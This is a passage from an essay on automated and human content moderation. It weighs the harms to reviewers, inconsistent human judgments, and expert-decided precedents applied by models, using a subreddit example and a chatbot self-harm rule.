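The EFF, an American digital rights group, took a harder line when platforms turned to automation early in the pandemic, asking that automated moderation be transparent, easy to appeal and temporary. In 2026 it called such moderation a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech, so of its three demands, only transparency and easy appeal remain.

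### The case against relying on people

Human review harms some of the people who do it. Moderators may spend their days looking at violence and sexual abuse, and Huang quotes a description of outsourced moderators as poorly paid, inadequately trained and traumatised. Having a reviewer watch a killing to confirm a label that nobody disputes causes suffering for very little benefit. The Oversight Board counts sparing moderators some of this harm as a benefit of using models.

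Under the argument from authority, people need to decide only the open questions, which takes far fewer viewings than labelling every violent video. Some of those questions will still involve terrible material. Facebook once removed the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, under its rule against child nudity, then restored it because of its historical importance. Whoever makes such a decision has to know what the picture shows, and the company owes that person time, support and the right to refuse.

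Outsourced reviewers also have no more authority over a policy than a model has. In 2023 a Pakistani politician told parliament that public officials, himself included, should be hanged for their part in a political crisis. A news outlet posted the speech on Facebook, and Meta's automated systems flagged the post 45 times as possible incitement. Two human reviewers disagreed about whether it broke the rules, and neither could settle what the rule meant. Meta's policy experts then ruled that the post could stay, and the Oversight Board upheld their decision.

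The reviewers' disagreement also supports the objection that people are inconsistent. If each reviewer had handled half of a thousand similar videos, the outcome for each video would have depended on who reviewed it. A model given the experts' ruling might treat all thousand alike.

A human check can also be an empty formality. Huang cites estimates that moderators take 10 to 30 seconds per item. At 20 seconds each, a reviewer would handle 1,440 items in eight hours without a break. Someone working at that speed can catch an obvious mistake but has no time to read a thread, consult earlier decisions or write a reason. If the company also expects reviewers to agree with the model, their approval mainly lets the company blame them for its mistakes.

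These objections are strong against using many hurried reviewers to make a system look accountable, but much weaker against a small group of people who write the policy, have time to think and can change the model's instructions.

### Recorded precedents

A company could have its policy experts decide a few boundary cases and have models apply those decisions to similar ones. The record of each decision would contain the item, its context, the label, the reason and the names of the experts who made it. Later experts could overrule a decision, and the record would show when the policy changed. Because the models' instructions include these decisions, the company needs a separate golden set to test the models.

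Experts can settle boundary cases at scale only if the cases resemble one another. Suppose a platform receives 20,000 boundary cases a day and its experts can decide 20 a week. If 500 of each day's cases are jokes in which people mock their own nationality, a single ruling could guide 500 labels every day.

Suppose the subreddit's moderators consider the europoor comment and rule: "Members may call themselves europoors, because the rule exists to protect people from attack." The original comment now has a clear label. Three new ones arrive:

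| New comment | Under the ruling's wording | Under the ruling's reason |
|---|---|---|
| "As a europoor, I buy the cheapest protein powder" | Allow | Allow |
| "My boss called me a europoor today" | Not covered | Allow |
| "I'm a europoor, and we are all thieves" | Allow | Remove |

The ruling has settled the most common kind of case, but applying it raises the same choice between wording and purpose as the original rule did. If the model makes that choice alone, it is again deciding what the policy means. The moderators could instead have it label each comment twice, once by the ruling's wording and once by its purpose, and send them any comment whose labels differ. They would also need to read a random sample of the rest, since the model may miss some differences.

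Appeals are another source of cases for the experts, and can include cases on which every model confidently gave the same answer. If the platform recorded a ruling on each appeal instead of only correcting the disputed label, it could apply that ruling to every similar post.

Precedents are less good at giving users a say. A subreddit's moderators can post a draft ruling and let members argue about it, but on a global platform a few experts may decide how people in a hundred countries can joke about themselves. Huang warns that a single standard of correctness can impose one set of values on users who reasonably disagree. Local rulings would reduce that danger, but they would mean more work for the experts and less consistency between countries.

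### A rule for a chatbot

An AI developer can use precedents too. Suppose it has a rule against assisting self-harm, and a user asks what dose of a common painkiller is lethal. The developer's experts might consult doctors and rule that the chatbot should always explain when to seek emergency help, but should withhold the figure if anything in the conversation suggests distress. A model judge could then check answers against that ruling. Unlike a panel's majority label, the ruling would have a reason and identifiable authors.

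The people affected would still have little say. A nurse whose question the chatbot refuses to answer may never learn which ruling caused the refusal. Article 20 of the DSA covers online platforms, which spread users' posts to the public, and does not clearly apply to a private exchange with a chatbot. The Oversight Board's inquiry concerns social media, and Huang expressly excludes rules for a model's own output from his argument. The developer therefore writes the rule, appoints the experts, chooses the judge and hears any complaint.

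The developer can answer that the chatbot is its own product. A nurse who is refused a figure can look it up elsewhere, whereas a platform that removes a comment silences its writer. This is a fair defence of many refusals, but it does not cover the opposite mistake, in which the chatbot gives the figure to someone who uses it to cause harm.

A right of appeal would not catch that mistake, because a person in danger who gets the answer they asked for will not complain. Someone outside the company would have to examine a sample of answers, including ones no user has disputed. The developer could publish its ruling, ask clinicians and people who have survived self-harm to challenge it, and give an outside body the power to reopen it. Without such a body, anyone who thinks the ruling is wrong can only ask the developer to reconsider.
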